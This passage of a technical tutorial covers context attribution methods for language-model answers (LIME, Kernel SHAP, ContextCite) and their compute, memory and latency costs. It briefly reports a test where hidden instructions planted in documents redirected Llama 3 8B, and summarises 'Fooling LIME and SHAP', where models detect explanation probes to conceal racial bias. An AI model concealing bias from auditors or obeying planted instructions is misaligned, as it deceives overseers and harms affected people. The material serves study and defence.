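These results concern scattered tokens in short texts. Llama and similar models have no mask token, so the practical ways to remove a whole sentence in the running example are to delete it or to block attention to it. Deleting it shifts the positions of all later tokens. Blocking attention preserves the positions, but the block has to apply in every layer, or the sentence's content will reach later tokens indirectly.

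Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, followed by "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The change in F then reflects both the loss of a true statement about Charlie and the addition of a false one about John.

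Filling the gap with likely text avoids broken passages but can make the removed sentence seem unimportant. If the rest of the context makes it easy to guess that the treaty was signed in Vienna, the filling will often mention Vienna again. Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute over whether this is a fault. Some researchers want to replace removed features without regard to the remaining ones, because that shows what the model itself responds to. Others object that this tests the model on inputs that never occur.

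### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each sentence once and takes the drop in the target score:

sᵢ = F(all sentences) − F(all sentences except i)

A prompt with 40 sentences requires 41 scoring passes, one for the unaltered prompt and one for each sentence removed. The sentence about Vienna scores 4.4, the drop in log-probability calculated earlier. A sentence that names Paris might get a negative score, because removing it could make the answer more probable. The method uses no random sampling, so a second run gives the same scores.

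Removing one sentence at a time fails when evidence is redundant. In the two-sentence example f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), removing either sentence alone leaves f at 1, so both score 0. To detect redundancy, a method has to remove sentences in combination.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes random combinations and fits a linear model to the results. Each altered prompt corresponds to a list z of zeros and ones, with zᵢ = 1 if sentence i is present. LIME first draws the number of sentences to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many at random. After scoring the altered prompts, it looks for the linear function

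g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w₄₀z₄₀

that minimizes the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (F(z) − g(z))²

The coefficients w₁ to w₄₀ are the attribution scores. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) depends on the distance D between the altered text and the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for D. If σ is 0.25 and D is the cosine distance between z and a list of 40 ones, an altered prompt that keeps 30 sentences has a weight of about 0.75, while one that keeps 10 has a weight of about 0.02.

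To keep explanations short, LIME also limits the number of nonzero coefficients to K. It selects K units with the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the coefficients of those units without the penalty.

The distance weights strongly affect the scores of redundant evidence. Suppose that in the two-sentence example the full text has a weight of 1, each text with one sentence has 0.5 and the empty text has 0.1. The best linear fit then gives each sentence a score of 0.2. If the weight of the empty text shrinks towards 0, so do both scores, and LIME makes the same mistake as leave-one-out. LIME therefore misses redundancy when the neighbourhood is narrow, because redundancy can only be detected from distant inputs.

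LIME has exposed faults that were not apparent from a classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one explanation, important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

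### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in f when that sentence is added, taken over all the orders in which the sentences could be added to an empty context. The two-sentence example has only two orders. In each, the sentence added first raises f from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each sentence averages 0.5, the same result as Integrated Gradients. Both families therefore include a method that detects the redundant evidence that plain gradients and leave-one-out miss.

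For d sentences, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of sentences that does not contain sentence i. Here |S| is the number of sentences in S, and F(S) is the target score when only those sentences are present. The fraction is the probability that a random order places exactly the members of S before sentence i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify this average with three requirements for explanations that assign one number to each unit and add them up:

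- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the base value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a unit that is absent from the original input gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much in every combination, its score must not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three. But the proof assumes "absent" has already been defined, so deletion and blocked attention each give their own set of Shapley values.

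Forty sentences have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so software has to estimate the values. One way is to shuffle the sentences, add them to an empty context one at a time and record each change in F. A single shuffle takes 41 passes and gives one estimate for every sentence. The average over several shuffles is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of shuffles.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values together. Like LIME, it scores random combinations and fits a linear function, but it uses these weights:

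π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

Here k is the number of sentences present and C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full contexts, so the fit has to match both exactly. In practice, the software sets the constant to F(empty) and requires the scores to add up to F(full) − F(empty). A fit to all subsets with these weights and no limit on the number of nonzero coefficients gives exactly the Shapley values.

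In the two-sentence example, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) have finite weights, and both weights are ½. The constant is 0 and the scores must add up to 1, so the fit minimizes ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)². The solution is again 0.5 for each sentence.

The weights are much larger for nearly full and nearly empty contexts than for those in between. If Kernel SHAP draws combinations of 40 sentences in proportion to these weights, about 24% of the altered prompts have either one sentence missing or only one sentence left. Prompts with only one sentence left are very different from those the system normally handles.

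### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for answers that a language model generates from a context. It takes four steps:

1. Create n altered prompts by keeping or deleting each sentence with probability ½, independently of the others.
2. Run a scoring pass on each prompt to get the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to the logit scale, y = log(p / (1 − p)).
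4. Fit a linear function to the values of y with the lasso and use its coefficients as scores.

If vₖ is the list of zeros and ones for altered prompt k, the last step minimizes

(1/2n) Σₖ (yₖ − b − w · vₖ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second term is the penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, with λ = 0.01 in the experiments.

The logit scale suits regression because a linear function can produce values outside the range from 0 to 1, but a probability must stay within it. For a long answer, the logit and the log-probability are almost the same. At a probability of 0.0012, for example, both are about −6.7. They differ much more for a short, confident answer. When the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-probability increases by only 0.009, but the logit increases by 2.3.

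The lasso assumes that only a few sentences matter. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. They removed the context sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the response by at least a factor of two. Often only a few sentences were relevant, even when the context was long. But this test is a form of leave-one-out, so it counts redundant sentences as irrelevant and may underestimate how many the model used.

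The lasso needs far fewer altered prompts than ordinary regression because so few coefficients differ from zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 altered prompts were enough for an accurate fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then compared methods on two question-answering datasets and one summarization dataset, using up to 1,000 examples from each. They measured how far the log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 altered prompts, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, attention weights and a text-similarity measure, and using 64 to 256 could improve it further. A smaller test on Llama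 3 70B also favoured ContextCite. Attention weights came close to it on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another model they tested.

In theory, the number of altered prompts needed grows in proportion to k · log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number of sentences. If k stays the same, going from 40 sentences to 1,000 nearly doubles the number of prompts. For 40 sentences, however, 32 altered prompts save little compared with the 40 that leave-one-out needs. At that size, the main reason to use ContextCite is that it tests sentences in combination.

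The scores predicted the effect of random removals less accurately when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer may depend on many separate words, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on responses whose cause was known. They hid instructions in documents to change Llama 3 8B's response. In 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score.

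ContextCite weights every combination equally, which produces a different average from Kernel SHAP's. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that different weightings in this kind of regression lead to different known ways of sharing credit. Without the lasso penalty, equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which is the average score with a sentence present minus the average with it absent. In the two-sentence example, f itself averages 1 with a given sentence present and 0.5 with it absent, so each sentence again scores 0.5.

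The results diverge when more sentences repeat the same fact. If any one of five sentences is enough for the answer, removing one matters only when the other four are also absent. That happens in 1 of 16 random combinations, so each sentence scores 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5. The lasso may then reduce these small scores to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to have trouble when many sentences contain the same information.

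Scoring a fixed answer can also hide the source of a sentence. Suppose the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." and a user wants to know the source of the second sentence. The first sentence precedes it in every scoring pass, so the model can predict the age without the context, and no context sentence gets a high score. Explaining the whole answer avoids this problem because the total then includes the probability of the birth year. The software can produce both explanations from the same passes if it saves the probability of each answer token.

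### Inputs unlike the training data

Altered texts are often out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything the model saw in training. The usual objection to using them is that the score may fall because the text is strange, not because information is missing. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak. For a particular trained model, there is no doubt that replacing part of the input caused the output to change.

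Hase and colleagues object that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random initial weights, so the scores don't just show what the model learned to treat as evidence, as readers expect. They describe a BERT classifier that learned the sentiment of single words and never saw the mask token during this training. Any explanation based on masking compares the classifier's output for a word with its output for the mask token, which the training data did nothing to determine.

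One proposal is to train the model on altered inputs too. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text with its original label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between most ways of removing tokens.

This solution requires retraining, so it cannot explain a model already in use. It also seems unsuitable for question answering from documents, because a model trained to give the same answer after the relevant sentence is removed would learn to guess when it has no evidence.

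Deleting sentences is probably less of a problem than masking, because a prompt with 20 retrieved sentences still looks like an ordinary prompt. Extreme cases such as an empty context are still unusual. Kernel SHAP's estimates depend on these cases more than ContextCite's do, because ContextCite removes about half of the sentences each time.

### Scores that depend on the random seed

LIME, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite choose their altered inputs at random, so two runs on the same answer can give different explanations. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for Kernel SHAP on BERT classifiers. It explained 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 MNLI sentence pairs with five random seeds. The table shows the average rank correlation between two runs (1 means identical rankings) and how many of the five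 highest-scoring tokens the runs shared.

| Altered inputs per text | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared top five | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

Two runs with 200 altered inputs, a common setting, shared about one of their top five tokens on a Yelp review. Rankings can differ even when the numerical differences between runs are small. With 25 altered inputs on Yelp, the mean squared error between runs rounded to 0.00, but the rankings were almost unrelated.

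Results were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single word or short phrase can decide the label, and that random samples of a long text are less likely to include it. Estimating Shapley values from 25 random orders was more stable than Kernel SHAP on Yelp, with a correlation of 0.84, and about as stable as Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples on MNLI, with a correlation of 0.75. It was slower than Kernel SHAP on both datasets.

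Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

Fixing the seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Using larger units helps more because there are fewer scores to estimate. An engineer can also run the method with two different seeds and check whether the same sentences score highest. If they don't, the method needs more altered inputs. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train a second model to predict the scores directly, which is also a way to speed up these methods.

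### Interactions that a sum cannot express

Even exact scores may not show how sentences interact. In the redundant example, either sentence is enough for the answer. If the answer requires both, as with f = x₁ · x₂, the Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5. A user who sees these values can't tell whether one sentence is enough or both are needed.

The difference appears in a measure of the pair:

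f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This difference is −1 for the redundant sentences and +1 for the sentences that work only together. For larger inputs, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, averages it over combinations of the other units. To limit the computation, an engineer can test only pairs of sentences that already seem important or that say nearly the same thing.

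Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear function fits the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend a stricter test on altered prompts set aside from the fitting. In the running example, an engineer could fit the function to 32 altered prompts and use it to predict the scores of another eight. Large errors would mean the 40 numbers are a poor summary of how the model used the context.

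### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

A developer can make LIME or SHAP produce misleading explanations by exploiting the difference between real and altered inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) builds models from three parts: a detector that labels each input as real or altered, a biased classifier for the real inputs, and a harmless classifier for the altered ones. Users therefore get biased decisions, while the explanations are based mostly on the harmless classifier's outputs.

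One of Slack and colleagues' datasets described 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted the risk of reoffending from race alone, while the harmless one used artificial features unrelated to race. The researchers report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any test case, and that the same was true of the corresponding sensitive attribute in two other datasets.

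All three datasets were tables of personal or community data, so the results don't show how well the attack works on text. Mask tokens would make the attack easy, because a detector could just look for them. Deleting whole sentences should make it harder, because the altered prompt resembles one from a search that returned fewer sentences. The detector in these experiments was also trained on the same kinds of altered inputs that LIME and SHAP later used. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep the removal method secret and to try more than one.

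## How to count the cost of an explanation

All the methods described so far consist of forward passes, backward passes or both, so an engineer can estimate the total computation, elapsed time and peak memory they need before running them. Total computation is the number of arithmetic operations, which largely determines the bill for hardware and electricity. Elapsed time is how long the calculation takes. Peak memory is the most memory it uses at any moment, and the calculation fails if this exceeds the memory of the GPU (the processor that runs the model). The estimates here are for one request on an otherwise idle machine. When several people use a system at once, queues add to the elapsed time.

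### Operations in a forward and a backward pass

A transformer spends nearly all its operations on multiplying activations by weight matrices. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

operations. In the running example, that is 2 × 8 billion × 1,050, or 16.8 trillion.

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the cost of the backward pass in the same way. Suppose a layer computes C = A · B, where A contains the activations and B the weights. If G is the gradient of the target score with respect to C, the chain rule gives two products:

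gradient for the activations = G · Bᵀ

gradient for the weights = Aᵀ · G

The backward pass can compute two gradients, one for the activations and one for the weights, and each takes as many operations as the forward multiplication. Training needs both, so it takes 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. An explanation needs only the gradient for the activations, so saliency takes 4, or 33.6 trillion operations in total in the running example. If the software also computes the weight gradients, the total rises to 50.4 trillion without improving the explanation.

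Training and explanation differ most in the first layer. In a layer-by-layer count by the research group Epoch AI, training computes only the weight gradient for that layer, because there are no earlier layers to adjust. A gradient-based explanation needs only the gradient with respect to the layer's input.

The rule of 2 operations per parameter leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other in the attention blocks, which grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of this computation to the matrix multiplications as T / 8D, where T is the number of tokens and D is the number of components in an embedding. With 1,050 tokens and 4,096 components, the ratio is about 3%, small enough to ignore. The two amounts are equal at about 33,000 tokens, so the rule underestimates the computation for very long contexts.

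Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The operation count depends on those active parameters, but the memory has to hold the model's full set.

### The running example in scoring passes

A convenient unit for measuring every method is the scoring pass, which takes 16.8 trillion operations. Saliency and gradient-times-input each take 2 units, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. Integrated Gradients repeats both passes at each step, so 50 steps take 100 units. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies also takes 100.

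Leave-one-out with 40 sentences needs 40 altered prompts, each 25 tokens shorter than the original. Together, the removed sentences add up to one full context of 1,000 tokens, so the cost is

(40 × 1,050 − 1,000) / 1,050 ≈ 39

scoring passes. The unaltered prompt adds one more, unless the system saved the probabilities of the answer tokens when it wrote the answer. The table assumes that it did.

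*AttriBoT* gives the number of operations for leave-one-out as 2PT|C|(|C| − 1), where P is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens per unit and |C| the number of units. For the running example, this comes to 624 trillion operations, slightly below the 656 trillion in the table because the formula leaves out the question and the answer.

ContextCite's altered prompts leave out half of the sentences and average 550 tokens, including the question and the answer. Scoring each one takes about half the compute of a full scoring pass, so 32 of them take about as much as 17 full passes. Estimating Shapley values from random orders also uses shorter prompts, but many more of them. Ten orders require 390 partly filled contexts and one empty one.

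Removing words one at a time takes far more compute. A context of 1,000 tokens has about 750 words, and each removal needs a new pass over a prompt that is barely shorter, so the total is equivalent to about 749 passes over the full prompt.

| Method | Altered inputs or steps | Scoring passes | Trillion operations | Estimated seconds on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scoring pass | – | 1 | 17 | 0.1 |
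| Saliency, gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 34 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 | 40 | 672 | 4.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 100 | 1,680 | 10.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 300 | 600 | 10,080 | 65 |
| ContextCite, 32 altered prompts | 32 | 17 | 282 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out, sentences | 40 | 39 | 656 | 4.2 |
| Shapley values, 10 random orders | 391 | 204 | 3,433 | 22 |
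| Leave-one-out, words | 750 | 749 | 12,584 | 81 |

The last column assumes that the GPU, an Nvidia A100, works at half its maximum speed.

The number of steps or units can affect compute more than whether a method uses gradients or perturbations. Saliency fits the common description of gradient-based methods as needing less compute than perturbation-based ones, but Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs about two and a half times as much as leave-one-out on sentences. Grouping the 40 sentences into eight passages reduces leave-one-out to 7 scoring passes, while going from 50 to 300 steps multiplies the compute for Integrated Gradients by six.

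A gradient-based method needs about the same amount of compute whether it scores words, sentences or passages, because adding up the token scores for each takes very little. This is a strong reason to consider gradients when users need scores for single words.

The families also differ in how much more computation they need as the context grows. If the search component returns 80 sentences instead of 40, saliency has to process about twice as many tokens, so its operations roughly double, to 66 trillion. Leave-one-out needs twice as many altered prompts, each about twice as long, so its operations roughly quadruple, to 2,592 trillion.

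Perturbation has the advantage when a system has to explain several parts of one answer, because the same 40 altered prompts can be used to explain each of the 30 answer tokens separately. Saliency needs a new backward pass for each token. With one shared forward pass, saliency needs the equivalent of about 31 scoring passes, which is close to what leave-one-out needs. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would need the equivalent of about 1,550.

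These ratios do not depend on the size of the model. With 70 billion parameters, a scoring pass takes 147 trillion operations, and every entry in the operations column is 8.75 times as large.

### Elapsed time and batching

Elapsed time depends on both the number of operations and how fast the hardware performs them. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but programs rarely reach that speed. At half that speed, a scoring pass in the running example takes about 0.11 seconds.

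The GPU also has to read the model's weights from memory. Eight billion weights at 2 bytes each take up 16 GB, which an A100 can read in about 8 milliseconds. When the model generates an answer, the GPU has to read the weights again for each new token. Generating 30 tokens therefore takes at least 0.24 seconds, although it involves less than 3% of the operations in a scoring pass.

Batching runs several inputs through the model together, so the GPU reads the weights only once. This helps most with short texts. On an A100, reading the weights takes longer than doing the calculations until a pass contains roughly 80 to 160 tokens, depending on how close the chip gets to its maximum speed. Fifty altered versions of a 10-token sentence can therefore run much faster together than one after another. A single 1,050-token prompt is already well above that range, so batching 40 of them saves little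 time.

More GPUs can reduce the elapsed time further, because the altered prompts don't depend on each other. Leave-one-out would take about 4.2 seconds on one A100 and just over 1 second on four, if each has its own copy of the weights. The total work stays the same, which is why *AttriBoT* measures compute in GPU-seconds, the number of GPUs multiplied by the seconds they run. With 40 GPUs, leave-one-out could finish before saliency, because all 40 forward passes would run at the same time, while saliency's backward pass can't start until its forward pass is complete.

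Running passes in parallel does not make any single pass faster. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* gives the example of 1,000 forward passes that run in parallel and take 1 second each. Each pass still takes 1 second, even though dividing the total elapsed time by 1,000 gives 1 millisecond. An engineer who reads that a system handles 100 explanations per second should therefore also ask how long each one takes.

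The steps of Integrated Gradients and the noisy copies in SmoothGrad can also run in parallel. Methods that choose each altered input based on earlier results can't run fully in parallel, because each round has to wait for the previous one.

### Memory for a backward pass

During ordinary inference, the model can discard most intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. It keeps only the keys and values, which are the vectors that later tokens use in the attention blocks. Their size in bytes is

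2 × tokens × layers × key-value heads × components per head × bytes per number

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 components. At 2 bytes per number, storing the keys and values for 1,050 tokens takes about 0.14 GB, much less than the 16 GB for the weights.

A backward pass needs many of the discarded results, because the derivative of a nonlinear function depends on the value it received. How To Scale Your Model counts roughly 20 intermediate results of embedding size per token and layer, which gives

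2 × 20 × tokens × embedding size × layers

bytes at 2 bytes per number. For the running example, that is 2 × 20 × 1,050 × 4,096 × 32, or about 5.5 GB. This is 40 times as much as the keys and values, and it raises the total from about 16 GB to nearly 22 GB.

The true figure may be lower, because the formula comes from training. As the two products above show, a layer needs its stored input A only to compute the weight gradient, so software that treats the weights as fixed can discard some of the results. If the software does compute weight gradients, it needs another 16 GB to hold them.

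If the program stores the complete table of attention weights for all 32 heads in every layer, 1,050 tokens take up another 2.3 GB of memory, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples that amount. FlashAttention, a widely used method that computes attention in small blocks, avoids storing this table.

Batching multiplies the memory needed for activations. Running eight steps of Integrated Gradients at once takes about 44 GB in addition to the weights, and running all 50 would take 275 GB. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB, so the 50 steps have to run in smaller batches.

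Gradient checkpointing uses less memory but more computation. The program stores only some of the activations and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. If it stores only the input to each layer, the running example needs about 0.3 GB for those inputs and another 0.2 GB for the layer it is working on. The recalculation adds about one forward pass, so saliency takes 3 scoring passes instead of 2.

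Perturbation-based methods need much less memory per input because they run no backward pass. By the same formula, one layer's activations for 40 full-length prompts take up about 7 GB. The logits can take up more. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a program that computes a logit for every vocabulary entry at every position produces over 10 GB of logits for these 40 prompts. Only the 30 positions in each prompt that predict the answer matter, and their logits take up about 0.3 GB.

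In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) ran ContextCite on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Memory for the logits, rather than time, limited their batch size, and they capped each batch at 32,768 tokens. If a batch still didn't fit, the program retried with one a quarter of the size. The retry kept the same random choices of sentences, so it did not change the scores.

Measurements confirm that computing gradients takes more memory than running a model forward, though how much more varies. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studies which attention heads in translation models matter for particular relations between words. Its gradient computations used more GPU memory even with smaller batches. But they saved time. For a model with 9 billion parameters, testing every combination of head and relation on one dataset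 would have taken 5,824 GPU-hours. Using gradients to select the most promising 3% and testing only those took 175 GPU-hours.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues measured a smaller difference in memory in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). Their method uses one forward pass and one modified backward pass, and they compared it with activation patching, which reruns the model for each component it scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, with paragraphs from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, peak memory was 17.5 GB for their method and 15.6 GB for activation patching. With short factual statements, the figures were 21.6 GB and 21.0 GB.

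### Measured times

Huang and Chan timed eight methods on IMDb film reviews, using one RTX 6000 Ada GPU with 48 GB of memory. The models had to answer with the single word "Positive" or "Negative". A typical review probably had around 160 words, since random scores average about one half and kept 80 words of a review on average in the same experiments. The table gives the average seconds per review.

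| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama time relative to attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 | 3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 | 21 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 | 56 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 | 146 |

The operation counts explain most of this order. Attention weights come from a single forward pass. Saliency and gradient times input add a backward pass, which doubles the time. DeepLIFT also runs the model on the reference input, which brings the count to four passes if the software sends both inputs through the backward pass. The measured ratios are 3.1 on Llama and 4.2 on Mistral.

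With 16 steps, Integrated Gradients should take 32 times as long as attention. The measured ratio is only 21, probably because Huang and Chan ran the steps in batches of eight and the reviews were short enough for batching to help.

ReAGent works in rounds, replacing tokens with alternatives from a second language model, RoBERTa. Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds with two probes each because its normal settings were too slow. If each probe needs one forward pass, the limit is 64 passes, close to the measured running time of 56 passes. Value Zeroing sets the internal vectors of individual tokens to zero and measures the effect, which takes many forward passes. It took as long as 146 passes, similar to the number of words in a review.

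Grad-ELLM is the exception, because it uses gradients but takes barely longer to run than attention. It needs gradients only at the attention layers whose scores it combines, and Huang and Chan chose a number of layers from 1 to 32 for each dataset and model. If it combines only the last few layers, the backward pass can stop early, which may explain the short running time.

Which methods are faster also depends on the settings. With 50 steps and the same time per step, Integrated Gradients would take about 20 seconds on Llama, longer than ReAGent took with its reduced settings. Testing with a one-word answer also favours gradient-based methods, because explaining each token of a longer answer separately would add a backward pass per token.

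The ratios are more informative than the times in seconds. A forward pass over 250 tokens takes about 4 trillion operations, which an A100 at half speed would finish in less than 0.03 seconds. The 0.31 seconds for attention on a different GPU must therefore include a lot of other work, such as preparing the input and running the explanation software. Optimizing the program could make every method much faster.

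A backward pass can also take longer than its operation count suggests. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, timed Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with questions from HotpotQA, which require several passages to answer. Their method, AT2, calculates scores from attention weights using coefficients learned in advance. It was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass, so the backward pass took up to four times as long as the forward pass. Computing weight gradients would explain a ratio of about 2, and the rest may come from moving stored activations in and out of memory. Saliency could then take as long as five forward passes instead of two, which is still far less than leave-one-out on 40 sentences.

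Longer inputs make the differences between methods more noticeable. Tang and colleagues explained statements in conversations between users and AI agents, using models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on 80 GB A100 GPUs. Conversations averaged 17 turns in the ConFETTI dataset and 27 in TauBench. On ConFETTI, averaged attention weights and AT2 each took about 0.2 seconds per statement, and AttnTrace, which reads attention weights from 30 shortened versions of the text, took about 3 seconds. ContextCite, using Qwen2.5 7B and 64 altered inputs, took 9.5 seconds on ConFETTI and 25.5 seconds on TauBench.

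Going by the table for the running example, 64 altered prompts would take about 3.6 seconds. Tang and colleagues' times are longer partly because they did not use FlashAttention, and probably also because many of the conversations were longer than 1,050 tokens.

Averages can hide very slow cases. Tang and colleagues used ContextCite repeatedly to trace a statement back through earlier turns of a conversation. On ConFETTI, the median time was 16.2 seconds and the slowest case took 207 seconds. On TauBench, the median was 52.4 seconds and the slowest case took 817 seconds. Long conversations made each forward pass slower and tended to require more rounds of tracing.

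Jantsch and colleagues found that the speed advantage of one backward pass over many forward passes can grow quickly with text length. On an A100 with 40 GB, their method was three times as fast as activation patching for short factual statements, but about 42 times as fast for SQuAD paragraphs. Activation patching had more components to test in the longer texts, and each test took longer.

Gradient-based methods lose some of their speed advantage when they need more than first derivatives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Even with approximations to save time, it is still slower on very long contexts than methods that use only attention weights or gradients.

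## Why users of a question-answering system wait for explanations

The system has to generate an answer before it can explain it. In the running example, the target score is the log-probability of 30 particular tokens, which are unknown until the model has written them. If the system displays the answer and the explanation together, the user waits for both. When many people share the same hardware, one person's explanation can also delay everyone else's answers.

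### One request from question to explanation

Before the explanation can begin, the search component retrieves documents, the model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (called "prefill"), and it then generates the answer token by token. *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) reports times for these three stages, averaged over seven sets of questions, for a model with 7 billion parameters handling one request at a time on an Nvidia H100. The table compares these measurements with estimates for the running example on an A100, which use the retrieval time from *LatentRAG*.

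| Stage | Measured (seconds) | Running example (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reading the prompt | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Writing the answer | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.43 |

By the earlier estimates, showing the answer and explanation together would lengthen the wait from 0.4 seconds to about 0.6 seconds with saliency, 4.6 with leave-one-out on sentences and 11.2 with Integrated Gradients at 50 steps. The difference is even larger for a system that streams its answers, displaying each token as soon as the model has generated it, because users could start reading after 0.2 seconds.

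Many systems take longer to answer. In agentic retrieval, the model writes its reasoning and a new search query several times before it answers. Zheng and Worring measured an average of 5.4 seconds for one such system, Search-R1, which spent 4.8 of those seconds writing the reasoning and queries. Faster serving software reduced the total to 1.5 seconds.

Commercial services add their own network delays and queues. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and nano 162 questions about the manuals of three machines, supplying the text in three ways. The median time to a complete answer was between 2.8 and 4.0 seconds and the mean between 4.7 and 5.4 seconds, but the slowest answers took 47 to 60 seconds. Answers did not take measurably longer when the prompt contained all the manuals, about 248,000 tokens, than when it contained about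 8,400 tokens of retrieved text. The token count alone is therefore a poor guide to the waiting time for a hosted model.

Some of the explanation work can start before the answer is complete. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) explains the search component separately, using Integrated Gradients to find the words that made a document match the question. This doesn't depend on the answer, so it could run while the language model is writing. The model could also process the 40 altered prompts for leave-one-out in advance and add the answer tokens later. But on a single GPU this early work would compete with writing the answer, and storing the keys and values for 40 prompts takes about 5.5 GB.

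### How long people are willing to wait

*Week 4*, a page of course notes on web development, quotes two response-time limits from the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. After about 1 second, a delay interrupts the user's flow of thought. After about 10 seconds, users want to do something else while they wait, and the program should show an estimated finish time. In *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (1984), Shneiderman reviewed experiments and concluded that frequent users generally prefer responses within a second.

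By these limits, saliency in the running example is fast enough to appear with the answer. The wait for leave-one-out would interrupt the user, and the wait for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps would probably lose their attention.

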